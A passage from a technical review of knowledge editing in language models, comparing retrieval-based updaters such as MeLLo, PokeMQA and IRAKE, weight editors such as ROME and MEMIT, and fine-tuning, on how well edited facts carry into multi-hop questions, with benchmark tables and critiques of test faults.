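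The prompts in the appendix suggest why the routing rule does little damage. The relevance check tests only whether an answer "directly addresses the question". An outdated answer such as "North America" does, so it should normally pass the check and never reach the rule.

The answers that do reach it are more likely to be of the wrong kind, such as a president's name in reply to a question about a country. This can happen when the search returns a fact that belongs to another hop. If the current hop has no update, the model is right to fall back on memory. The rule may therefore work mainly by filtering out bad search results. The "own answer" could also simply be the one the model has just given with the evidence in view, in which case the high-confidence branch changes nothing. Xu and colleagues don't report how often each branch ran or how often it was right.

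Most of the gain on MQuAKE comes from another part of MIRAGE. This part watches for a model that skips the split, repeats itself or stops too early, and then steps in, for example with a template that makes the model split the question. The final-answer scores for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct show how much each part adds:

| Method | MQuAKE, one case | MQuAKE, all cases | NEXUS, one case | NEXUS, all cases |
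|---|---|---|---|---|
| PokeMQA | 61.28 | 43.19 | 59.12 | 47.69 |
| With relevance check and routing | 64.01 | 44.08 | 63.23 | 48.46 |
| With chain correction | 67.94 | 45.21 | 63.57 | 49.01 |
| With both | 68.41 | 45.22 | 64.22 | 49.21 |

Once chain correction is in place, the relevance check and routing add between 0.01 and 0.65 points. On MQuAKE with one case stored, the gain is 0.47 points, about 14 questions out of 3,000. There are no error bars, so this gain could be due to chance.

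MIRAGE's lead also depends on the PokeMQA scores used for comparison. In their PokeMQA paper, Gu and colleagues report 67.27% and 45.87% with this model on MQuAKE, compared with 61.28% and 43.19% in the table. Against the higher scores, MIRAGE is about a point ahead with one case stored and slightly behind with all of them stored.

The strongest result is for GPT-4o on NEXUS, where MIRAGE raised accuracy from 52.15% to 73.65% with one case stored. With all cases stored, the gain shrank from 21.5 points to 2, so MIRAGE seems to help most when the search is easy.

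### When the question splits badly

A model may not split the question into sub-questions at all. In one failed attempt at the Celine Dion example, the model answers "North America" straight away, so the system never looks up the changed fact. Xu and colleagues found that this was the most common fault in the chain (42.3%), followed by a missing next sub-question (28.6%) and two sub-questions that retrieved the same answer (18.8%).

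Sub-questions can also come in the wrong order. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) points out that a chain in the wrong order can't lead to the right answer, and that neither MeLLo nor PokeMQA checks for this.

Splitting a question into reasonable sub-questions may still miss the update if they don't match how the store records the fact. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, call this edit skipping. Suppose the store records who the US president is, and the question asks where the First Lady was born. If the model's first sub-question is "Who is the First Lady?", that sub-question combines two hops and bypasses the fact about the president. A sub-question can also be too narrow, as when the store contains the fact that Los Angeles is in Asia, but PokeMQA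 generates a sub-question about which state the city is in.

Their method, IRAKE, searches the store before it splits the question. If it finds a fact that looks useful, it guides the split by showing the model the question that fact would answer, such as "Who is the US president?" It doesn't show the fact itself, because a fact that contradicts the model's training might disrupt the reasoning. With LLaMA-3-8B and all changed facts stored, IRAKE scored 55.24% with this guidance and 42.10% without it. The guidance can also mislead the model, so if a guided split doesn't lead to a stored fact, IRAKE goes back and tries an unguided one.

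### When the search returns the wrong fact

Most comparisons test only questions whose answers have changed. A system could do well on these by using stored updates too readily, then fail on questions whose answers have stayed the same. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested both kinds together and found that existing methods often retrieved an unrelated update for a reasoning step that needed none.

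A trained search component may also work poorly on facts unlike those in its training data. PokeMQA's classifiers were trained on other MQuAKE cases. Gu and colleagues removed any training fact that shared both its subject and its relation with a test fact, but MQuAKE has only 37 kinds of relation, so the training and test facts still look much alike.

On a repaired set with separate training and test parts, and with all changes stored, Vicuna-7B with PokeMQA answered 30.8% of the changed questions correctly in the training part and 3.3% in the test part. Mistral-7B with PokeMQA scored 27.4% and 4.0%. The test part is harder in general, since MeLLo, which needs no training, also did worse there (with Vicuna-7B, 7.7% in the training part and 4.6% in the test part). But PokeMQA's drop is much larger, so much of its earlier success may have depended on familiar kinds of facts.

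GWalk stores updates as a graph instead of sentences. The model turns the question into a starting name and a list of relations, such as "citizenship" and then "official language". GWalk finds the name in the graph, then looks for a matching relation connected to it. This makes it less likely to fetch a fact about the wrong person just because the sentences look similar. GWalk always uses the stored answer if both match closely enough, and otherwise uses the model's own. This rule fits the aim of updating better than MIRAGE's does, but it depends on the match being correct. With all changes stored, GWalk scored 54.4% on Mistral-7B across changed and unchanged questions, compared with 21.3% for MeLLo.

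### When the model ignores the fact it was given

A model may find the right evidence and still not use it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how often search agents used evidence that supported the right answer after retrieving it. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1.

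The agents mostly searched for support for their own guesses instead of following leads from what they had found. MeLLo's tentative answers could encourage the same habit, but the tasks differ. An agent on a long search can pass over a useful document for many reasons, and the evidence didn't necessarily contradict anything it remembered.

### Do stronger models help?

Liu and colleagues reran the methods on three models from 2024, using the 2,002 MQuAKE cases that remain after removing the 998 with contradictory answers. These are the percentages with all changed facts stored:

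| Model | MeLLo, final | MeLLo, hop-wise | PokeMQA, final | PokeMQA, hop-wise | IRAKE, final | IRAKE, hop-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 14.33 | 7.30 | 36.81 | 24.97 | 55.24 | 44.80 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 34.86 | 22.27 | 44.78 | 33.76 | 50.51 | 38.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.20 | 5.40 | 34.73 | 23.77 | 46.75 | 42.11 |

Using a newer model clearly isn't enough to make MeLLo accurate. In Gu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini scored 17.20% with MeLLo, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 35.27%, despite the faulty cases in the test set. MeLLo depends on the model copying the format of its worked examples, and Zhong and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B often failed to do so. Such failures might also partly explain why MeLLo did little better than closed-book answering on most of the models Feng and colleagues tested, using Wikidata questions and each question's own facts.

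Part of IRAKE's lead comes from a library of 500 solved examples from the same family of questions. Without the library, its final-answer score on LLaMA-3-8B falls to 51.59%, which is still well ahead of PokeMQA's.

The closest evidence for models from 2026 comes from tests without conflicting facts. *AgentHop* (2026) had 19 models search for scientific papers and answer questions that required either one paper or two. Some models mainly had trouble finding the papers. Gemma-4-31B answered correctly 86.1% of the time when it had found both papers, but it found both for only about 52% of the questions. Other models had trouble combining the papers. MiniMax-M2.7 found the papers about as often as the leading open models, but once it had them, its success rate was 17 points lower on questions that required two papers than on those that required one.

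## Editing single facts in the model's weights

MeLLo and its successors leave the model's weights unchanged and correct its answers from outside at each step. Weight editing changes the stored fact, so the model should not need a longer prompt or a search. To help with multi-hop questions, the edit has to take effect wherever the fact matters, including in questions that don't mention the fact's subject.

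### How ROME rewrites one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. A transformer processes text in layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between words, and a feed-forward network transforms the information at each word separately.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". It then added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, it kept the noise but restored one internal state from the run without noise. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring only a feed-forward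 output brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output.

From this they hypothesised that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network act as stores of keys and values. Each has two weight matrices. The first produces a vector *k*, the key, which represents the subject. The second, *W*, turns the key into a value, *v* = *Wk*, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. ROME changes only *W*, in three steps:

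1. Find the key. ROME runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys to get *k*ₙ.
2. Find the value. With the weights fixed, it searches for an output *v*ₙ that makes the model predict the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Insert the pair. It replaces *W* with

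*W*ₙ = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*ₙ)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*ₙ − *Wk*ₙ) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*ₙ)ᵀ*k*ₙ).

*C* = *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are keys that ordinary text produces. Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from Wikipedia. The numerator of *Λ* is the difference between the layer's desired and current outputs. Multiplying *W*ₙ by *k*ₙ yields exactly *v*ₙ. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by *Λ* times (*C*⁻¹*k*ₙ)ᵀ*k*, which is small when the two keys have little in common. The added matrix is one column times one row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

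In tests of single edits, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer for 99.8% of 10,000 facts, up from 22.2% before editing. But the edit takes effect only when the edited layer receives a key close to *k*ₙ. A question that names the Space Needle produces such a key, but one that only describes the tower may not.

### MEMIT and large batches of edits

ROME handles one fact at a time, and repeated edits interfere with each other. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, to insert thousands of facts together. For each layer it edits, the change to *W* is

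*Δ* = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where *R* = *V*₁ − *WK*₁.

The columns of *K*₁ and *V*₁ are the new keys and values, and *R* is the error the old weights make on them. *C*₀ corresponds to *C* in ROME, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the update preserves the old associations. MEMIT minimises the combined squared error on old and new associations, whereas ROME requires new facts to fit exactly.

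MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, these are layers 3 to 8. The method computes the state that layer 8 should produce, then closes a sixth of the gap between the current state and that target at layer 3, a fifth of the remaining gap at layer 4, and so on.

After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME applied one edit after another. Its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed with MEMIT (from 27.0% to 26.6%) but fell to 0.9% with ROME.

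Repeated edits with MEMIT also do damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that successive edits with either ROME or MEMIT increasingly disturbed other facts in GPT-J and erased earlier edits, though MEMIT erased just over a third as many as ROME did.

### Recalling an edit and reasoning from it

These tests ask about the edited fact itself, sometimes in different words, while *MQuAKE* tests what should follow from the edit. Each of its questions requires combining a chain of two to four Wikidata facts, each of which GPT-J could recall separately. The researchers replaced one or more facts in each chain with counterfactual ones and worked out the new answer. One question asks for the capital of the country of which the Indian actor Kamal Haasan is a citizen. If an edit makes him a US citizen, the answer changes from New Delhi to Washington,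 D.C.

GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of each question, and a case counts as solved if the edited model answers any one of them correctly. Even with this lenient rule, GPT-J did badly:

| GPT-J | Recalls the edited fact | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions, with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing (original answers) | – | 40.5% | – |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

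These scores come from a later, corrected version of the paper. The original *MQuAKE* paper of 2023 reported 43.4% before editing and 7.6% after editing with ROME. Both sets of scores are for a model that was already two years old when the test appeared.

Failed edits explain little of the gap. Each case changes about two facts on average, so if recalling one were independent of recalling the other, GPT-J would recall both in about 78% of cases after ROME.

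GPT-J failed most multi-hop questions even before editing, when it could recall every fact, so its weakness at such questions explains more of the failures than editing does. Editing lowered its accuracy from 40.5% to 7.4%, but this drop probably overstates the harm. Some of the original answers will have appeared in the training text close to the names in the question, so the model could give them without working through the chain, which it could not do for counterfactual answers.

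### What changed after the corrections

Zhong and colleagues also found that changed cases can conflict with unchanged ones, depending on how researchers use the test. For example, one edit makes Haasan a US citizen, but an unchanged case that asks which continent his country is on still lists "Asia" as the correct answer. With the facts of just 100 cases changed, such conflicts affected 67% of the 3,000 counterfactual cases and 76% of the cases in a companion set of real updates. The original procedure avoids this problem because it scores only the changed cases.

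Zhong and colleagues repaired the faults separately and retested Llama-3.1-8B with GWalk, their retrieval method. The scores cover changed and unchanged cases together:

| Fault repaired | 100 cases changed | 1,000 changed | All 3,000 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 42.7% | 39.6% |
| Conflicts among changed cases | 46.8% | 53.3% | 71.4% |
| Conflicts between changed and unchanged cases | 71.2% | 61.7% | 39.9% |
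| Incomplete questions | 49.3% | 47.2% | 45.1% |
| All | 76.8% | 75.0% | 71.5% |

A method that handled updates well could therefore lose 30 points to faults in the test. Fixing those faults didn't help weight editors as much. The fix for retrieval methods hides conflicting facts from the store separately for each question, and doing the same for weight editors would mean re-editing the model every time. So Zhong and colleagues built a set of 6,334 cases that don't conflict with each other. On this set, ROME scored below 1% with Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, however many cases they edited.

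That score is more evidence of damage to the models than of failed reasoning. When only 100 cases had changed, nearly all the questions were about facts that should have stayed the same, and the models got those wrong too. MEND, an editor that uses a second trained network to compute the weight changes, scored between 12% and 13% in the same setting.

The corrections matter less for the 7.4% in the table for GPT-J. Cases can't conflict with each other when only one case's facts are edited, and incomplete questions affect about a fifth of the cases, far too few to explain the gap between 88.3% and 7.4%.

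### Why an edit can come too early

The order of the layers may explain this. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how six unedited models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that the model answered correctly with part of the prompt missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

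Researchers tested what an internal state represents by copying it into another prompt that makes the model describe an entity. If the model then wrote "John Lennon", the state contained the bridge entity. Lennon appeared mostly in early layers at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine", while "Yoko Ono" appeared mostly in later layers at the end of the whole prompt.

When LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 9 on average and the final answer at around layer 14. When it knew both facts but failed to combine them, the averages were layers 12 and 17. The bridge entity appeared later in the failures for four of the six models, though in LLaMA 2 7B the difference was tiny.

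A model runs through its layers once, in order. If it identifies Lennon at layer 12, only later layers can supply facts about him, but the fact about his wife may be stored in layer 6.

Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a state from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue. At least one transfer produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the cases the model had originally failed, depending on the model and the position in the prompt. This supports the account, but the rates are upper limits, because a model with 32 layers has hundreds of possible layer pairs and some successes may be luck.

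If a model resolves the hops of a question in successive layers, the effect of a weight edit can depend on which hop uses the edited fact. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers by default, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If the edited fact is the first hop, the question names its subject, so the model can form the key that retrieves the new fact in time for layer 6. If it is the second hop, its subject is the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop. The model may not identify that entity until after layer 6, and any copy of the old fact in later layers can still produce the old answer.

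MEMIT edits GPT-J no later than layer 8, so it should have the same problem. Chain-of-thought should help, because the model writes the bridge entity's name and then processes it from the first layer. It did help in MQuAKE, but ROME's 19.9% with chain-of-thought is still far below its 88.3% recall, so the order of the layers can't be the only obstacle.

Some newer editing methods also change later layers. *CaKE* (2025) classes ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as early-layer editors, while WISE adds parameters in later layers. IFMET, from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), edits both early and later layers, using multi-hop prompts for the later edit.

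### Putting the same fact in several layers

He, Chen and colleagues (January 2026) tested the prediction with ROME in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. They edited GPT-J at different depths and asked two-hop MQuAKE questions, 240 with the first hop changed and 359 with the second. Worked examples in the prompt encouraged direct answers, so the model had to combine the facts internally. They also tried "redundant editing", which computes the edit separately for several layers and inserts all the copies.

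In the table below, "recall" is accuracy on a rephrased question about the edited fact. The last column comes from 100 edits in a different dataset, CounterFact, and gives the share of similar subjects for which the model still prefers the original fact. For instance, if an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, other Seattle landmarks should stay in Seattle.

| Layers edited | Hop 1 edited: recall | Hop 1 edited: two-hop answer | Hop 2 edited: recall | Hop 2 edited: two-hop answer | Similar facts preserved |
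|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 96.7% | 25.4% | 88.9% | 16.2% | 38.8% |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 97.5% | 22.5% | 89.4% | 25.3% | 16.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

When only one layer is edited, an early edit works better for hop 1 and a late edit works better for hop 2, as predicted. The effect on hop 2 is larger than it looks because late edits are much worse at basic recall. The two-hop score is only about a twentieth of the recall score at layer 5, but more than a third of it at layer 20.

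He and colleagues attribute the poor recall of late edits to the keys. The cosine similarity between the subject's key in the original prompt and its key in a rephrased one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25 (1 means that the two vectors point the same way). A late edit therefore works for a narrower range of wordings, even when it is made at the right point in the chain.

With six layers edited, average accuracy over the two kinds of question rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, which the abstract presents as a 96% increase. The whole gain came from questions where hop 2 was changed, while accuracy on questions where hop 1 was changed fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

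Some of the gain may not come from reasoning. In one of the study's examples, an edit changes the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain, so the right answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" becomes "Spain", the word that the edit inserted. A model that output "Spain" for every question about a location would also be right. With six layers edited, the model ranked the new answer above the old one for 83% of similar subjects whose answer should not have changed. Its accuracy on the unedited first hop also fell from 74.9% to 50.1%.

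Asking the model where other buildings are located after the same edit would show how much of the 39.8% comes from indiscriminate repetition. Early in training, Yamin and colleagues' small model used a similar shortcut by repeating the last entity in the premise.

When the edit changes hop 1, the model gets the question wrong if it just repeats the inserted word, and He and colleagues found that it often did. They removed the hop-1 answer from the model's candidates and counted how many more questions it answered correctly. By this measure, the hop-1 answer had blocked 3.2% of the otherwise correct final answers in the unedited model, 29.8% with layer 5 edited, and 55.8% with all six layers edited. These percentages are only a rough guide because the counts behind them don't match the accuracy table.

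The original answer stayed among the ten most likely words in 46% of cases after an edit. ROME apparently adds a stronger signal on top of the old fact rather than erasing it. Repeating the edit in more layers strengthens that signal further but makes the text less fluent. A fluency measure based on the variety of word sequences fell from 621 with layer 5 edited to 290 with all six edited.

### Ripple effects beyond GPT-J

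One changed fact should alter many others, which researchers call ripple effects. Cohen and colleagues built a test called RippleEdits to measure them, and Zhong and colleagues ran its two-hop questions on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023. They changed one fact at a time, either with ROME or by putting it in the prompt:

| Facts changed | ROME, hop 1 | ROME, hop 2 | In the prompt, hop 1 | In the prompt, hop 2 |
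|---|---|---|---|---|
| About popular entities | 37.4% | 16.2% | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| Recent | 47.8% | 50.0% | 74.8% | 85.0% |
| Random | 35.5% | 49.5% | 73.8% | 80.3% |

The prompt outperforms ROME in every column, as expected from the earlier comparisons of ways to supply facts. But ROME's results don't fit the layer account well. If early edits generally came too soon to affect the second hop, hop 2 should be weaker than hop 1 throughout. It is much weaker for popular entities, but slightly stronger for recent facts and clearly stronger for random ones.

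This doesn't refute the account, because the questions differ between the two columns and some may have answers that are easier to guess. Llama 2 may also store facts at different depths than GPT-J. But the clean reversal that He and colleagues found in GPT-J may not hold for other models or other kinds of fact.

### Inferences that compare or count

Following a chain is only one way to use a fact. Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, built ReCoE, a set of 5,037 questions that need six other kinds of inference:

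| Kind | Example | Changed facts per question, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | What is the largest city in British Columbia? | 6 |
| Comparative | Which distilled spirit has an alcohol content of 35% or less? | 6 |
| Sorting | Put Nanaimo, Victoria and Seattle in order of size | 6 |
| Counting | How many symphonies did Beethoven compose? | 2 |
| Aggregation | How many states and provinces do the US, Canada and Mexico have together? | 1 |
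| Subtraction | How many more provinces does Mexico have than Canada? | 1 |

For the first three kinds, they swapped the supporting facts of the right answer with those of a wrong one, so that Vancouver, for example, took on the size of a smaller city. For the others, they changed the numbers. They then measured how often a model that had given the original answer switched to the new one.

The models were Tülu, versions of Llama trained to follow instructions, with up to 33 billion parameters. Both MEMIT and fine-tuning did poorly, scoring close to zero on some kinds of inference. The edited models recalled fewer of the relevant facts. Those edited with MEMIT also often wrote incoherent reasoning, and chain-of-thought can't make up for that damage to the model's ability to write.

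The form of the facts adds to the difficulty. ROME and MEMIT need a subject, a relation and a single new object, but many facts in ReCoE have long, complex subjects or more than one correct object, which makes it less clear where the key should come from. The number of edits also matters, because a superlative question needs several changed facts at once. ReCoE therefore shows that editing fails on these questions, but it can't show that comparing is harder for an edited model than following a chain.

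### Editing a separate memory

Some newer models have a lookup table that offers another place to edit facts. In DeepSeek's Engram design, the model looks up short sequences of tokens in a table of learned vectors and adds what it finds to its computation. Recent models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use such tables. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) updates facts by editing the table and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

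Like ROME, the method first finds an internal change that makes the model predict the new answer. It has the model generate several phrasings of the same fact, then adjusts the table entries they activate. Entries for short or common sequences affect many unrelated sentences, so the method penalises changes to them more heavily.

On CounterFact, the edited model gave the new answer for 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of unseen phrasings, where the best competing method reached 67.1%. The score for unrelated facts fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%, so this editor avoids most of the damage that redundant editing caused in GPT-J.

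In late 2026, Cai and colleagues compared EngramEdit with other editing methods on MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions. With chain-of-thought, models edited with EngramEdit answered nearly three times as many questions correctly as those edited with the strongest competing method. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, that competitor can't have scored much above a third, so multi-hop questions were still hard for the other methods tested.

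This result probably requires the written reasoning. An edited table entry has an effect only when its sequence of tokens appears in the text. If the edit concerns the second hop, the question doesn't contain the bridge entity's name, so a model that answers immediately never looks up the edited entry. With chain-of-thought, the model writes the name and can then look up the entry.

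## Learning new facts by fine-tuning and then combining them

Fine-tuning, like weight editing, stores new facts inside the network. Fine-tuned models can recall these facts almost perfectly, but they often fail to combine them unless they write out the steps. This happens even though fine-tuning usually trains a model on several wordings of each fact and can change weights throughout the network, which might help the model use the facts more flexibly.

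### Invented couples and their birthplaces

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with 693 invented triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. A model can't have memorised the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" from its original training text.

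Each triplet gave four kinds of training example. Two covered the single facts, one answered the two-hop question step by step, and one answered it directly. Templates turned each into 30 wordings. For 450 triplets, the models trained on all four kinds so they could learn how two-hop questions work. For the other 243, they trained only on the single facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. The training set had 68,580 examples.

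The researchers fine-tuned four models from 2024: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, although GPT-4o was worse at combining them than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When the models had to answer without writing out the steps, their accuracy stayed at chance.

A model can make partial progress without becoming more accurate, so the researchers also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. For the two open models, the loss on the correct cities was almost the same as the loss on the same cities in shuffled order, so training hadn't moved these models even slightly towards the right answers. Changing the mix of training examples didn't help. Without the step-by-step examples, Llama 3 8B got worse at written reasoning, and its direct answers stayed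 at chance.

These facts are new and contradict nothing the models had learned, so the study separates the difficulty of combining facts from the difficulty of handling conflicting knowledge. A model that fails to reason from a fine-tuned update might fail just as badly if it had no old fact to override.

### Two repairs that failed

One possible cause is the order of the layers, which may also limit weight edits. To test this, Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages only in layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces only in layers 12 to 24. They then trained the whole network on two-hop questions. They went through all the stages twice because each stage can erase earlier learning. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

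They also argue that layer order couldn't explain the whole failure. If fine-tuning spread facts evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. But they didn't measure which layers the facts ended up in. The staged training also made the model worse at single facts and at written reasoning, which weakens the experiment as evidence.

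In the other repair, the researchers tried to make the model work out the spouse internally. They added a training objective at layer 10 of 32, applied at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "Russ's spouse". One version rewarded an internal state from which the model would output "Hay". The other rewarded an internal state similar to the vector that represents "Hay" when the word appears in the input.

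The model learned to meet these objectives for the training triplets but not for the held-out ones, and its direct answers didn't improve. It had apparently memorised the right internal states instead of learning to look up a spouse. The researchers also note that neither objective encouraged the model to use the spouse for a second lookup.

### When direct answers do work

The models did better when the two facts appeared together. When each training document stated the marriage and then the birthplace, Llama 3 8B answered above chance without written steps. Extra details between the two facts, such as the couple's heights, made little difference. With facts about ten other couples between the two, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still better than chance.

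This may not involve two lookups, because when "Russ" and "Showing" appear in the same document, the model can learn to associate them directly, as Balesni and colleagues suggest. The model also succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples. In that case it didn't have to retrieve either fact from its weights.

The best evidence of real two-hop reasoning comes from combining a new fact with one from pretraining, the model's original training. The researchers built 17 sets of about 20 facts that linked fictional people to real things. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and answered about 65% of the questions about the real things, such as who created Scala.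 It answered about 20% of the combined questions directly, or roughly three in ten of those for which it could recall both facts.

They conclude that a model can combine two separately learned facts as long as one comes from pretraining. But they tested only one order, with the new fact first and the pretrained fact second, as in the question about Starmer's wife. They didn't test whether a model can go from a pretrained fact to a fine-tuned one.

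### Why a model may recall a fact but not use it

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from how the model represents the bridge entity. Training on Russ's marriage teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. When the model answers directly, one internal state has to serve both purposes. Writing the name first avoids this problem because the output then becomes an input.

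*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a much smaller model, an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on artificial facts. The training data contained every fact on its own, and some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already been the second hop of a training question, but it never learned to do so if that fact had appeared only on its own.

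In both cases, the lower layers identified the bridge entity correctly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that training on single facts had taught the upper layers only to turn a finished answer into an output, so those layers couldn't look up another fact. Training them on facts represented as internal states improved the results. A looped design, in which the bottom four and top four layers share weights, also helped because it lets the model use the same lookup twice.

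The birthplaces in the held-out triplets had also appeared only on their own, which fits this explanation. The creator of Scala, by contrast, was probably mentioned in many pretraining texts, some of which may have referred to the language indirectly. That could be why Llama 3 8B answered the combined questions about Scala but not those about Hay. Neither study tested this.

### Newer models and facts from pretraining

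In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared facts in memory with facts in the prompt, using open models with reasoning turned off. They included a chain of remembered facts only if the model could recall every fact in it. For the prompt test, they gave the people and things invented names and mixed in 16 other chains.

With two hops, the highlighted DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined remembered facts in 37% to 64% of cases and facts from the prompt in every case. With three hops, they still combined the facts in at least 94% of chains given in the prompt. With four or more hops, they combined the facts in at most 12% of chains held in memory. When the prompt contained the real facts, so that memory could also help, the models answered 36% to 71% of six-hop questions correctly.

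Putting the facts in the prompt isn't always enough, however, and the skill of combining them can appear late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of 8 billion parameters pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The models then had to give the birth year of one of those others. Only the transformers beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, scoring about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

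Commercial models have become much better at combining remembered facts without writing out the steps. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. In tests from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

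Gemini 3 Pro's scores depend partly on a meaningless count from 1 to 300 placed after the question, which gives the model more computation before it answers. Without the count, it scored 46% and 18%. The model also has no setting that turns reasoning off. The test counted replies with visible reasoning as wrong, but the model may still have done some hidden reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra went further in September 2026. It was asked to name a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as a grain. The question described the grain only as the source of a country's national drink, and the country only by its flag. Astra gave the right name in all 20 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so once. On a longer chain that began with Einstein's birthplace, Astra succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts. The interface reported no reasoning tokens.

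The test had only 24 questions, all written by hand, so the results show what Astra can do but not how often it would succeed in general. Astra has a looped design, like the one that helped Zhang and colleagues' small model. Looping may explain part of Astra's lead over Sol, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the lead is due to looping.

These results show that the failure with Russ and Hay isn't a general limit on reasoning without written steps, but they don't show that Gemini 3 Pro or Astra could use an injected fact in the same way. The tests used only unaltered facts that probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining. A fact added by fine-tuning usually comes from much less text and may have to replace an old one. Llama 3 8B's results differed sharply between new and pretrained facts, so success with one kind doesn't reliably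 predict success with the other.

### Fine-tuned facts that contradict training

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the harder case with counterfactual facts from MQuAKE. For example, a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then has to name the head of state of that person's country. Plain fine-tuning made 40 passes over one sentence stating the new fact and six paraphrases of it. Each case had its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

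The models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, and before fine-tuning they knew 86% to 91% of the facts needed for the next hop. These are the percentages of correct direct answers to 213 questions in which a changed fact leads to an unchanged one:

| Facts used in the chain | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before fine-tuning | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| After plain fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
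| After CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| After LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

CaKE, which adds practice questions written by another language model, did no better than plain fine-tuning here. Its gains elsewhere came entirely from questions whose answers were already in its training text. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 38% after plain fine-tuning, compared with 61% with its original facts.

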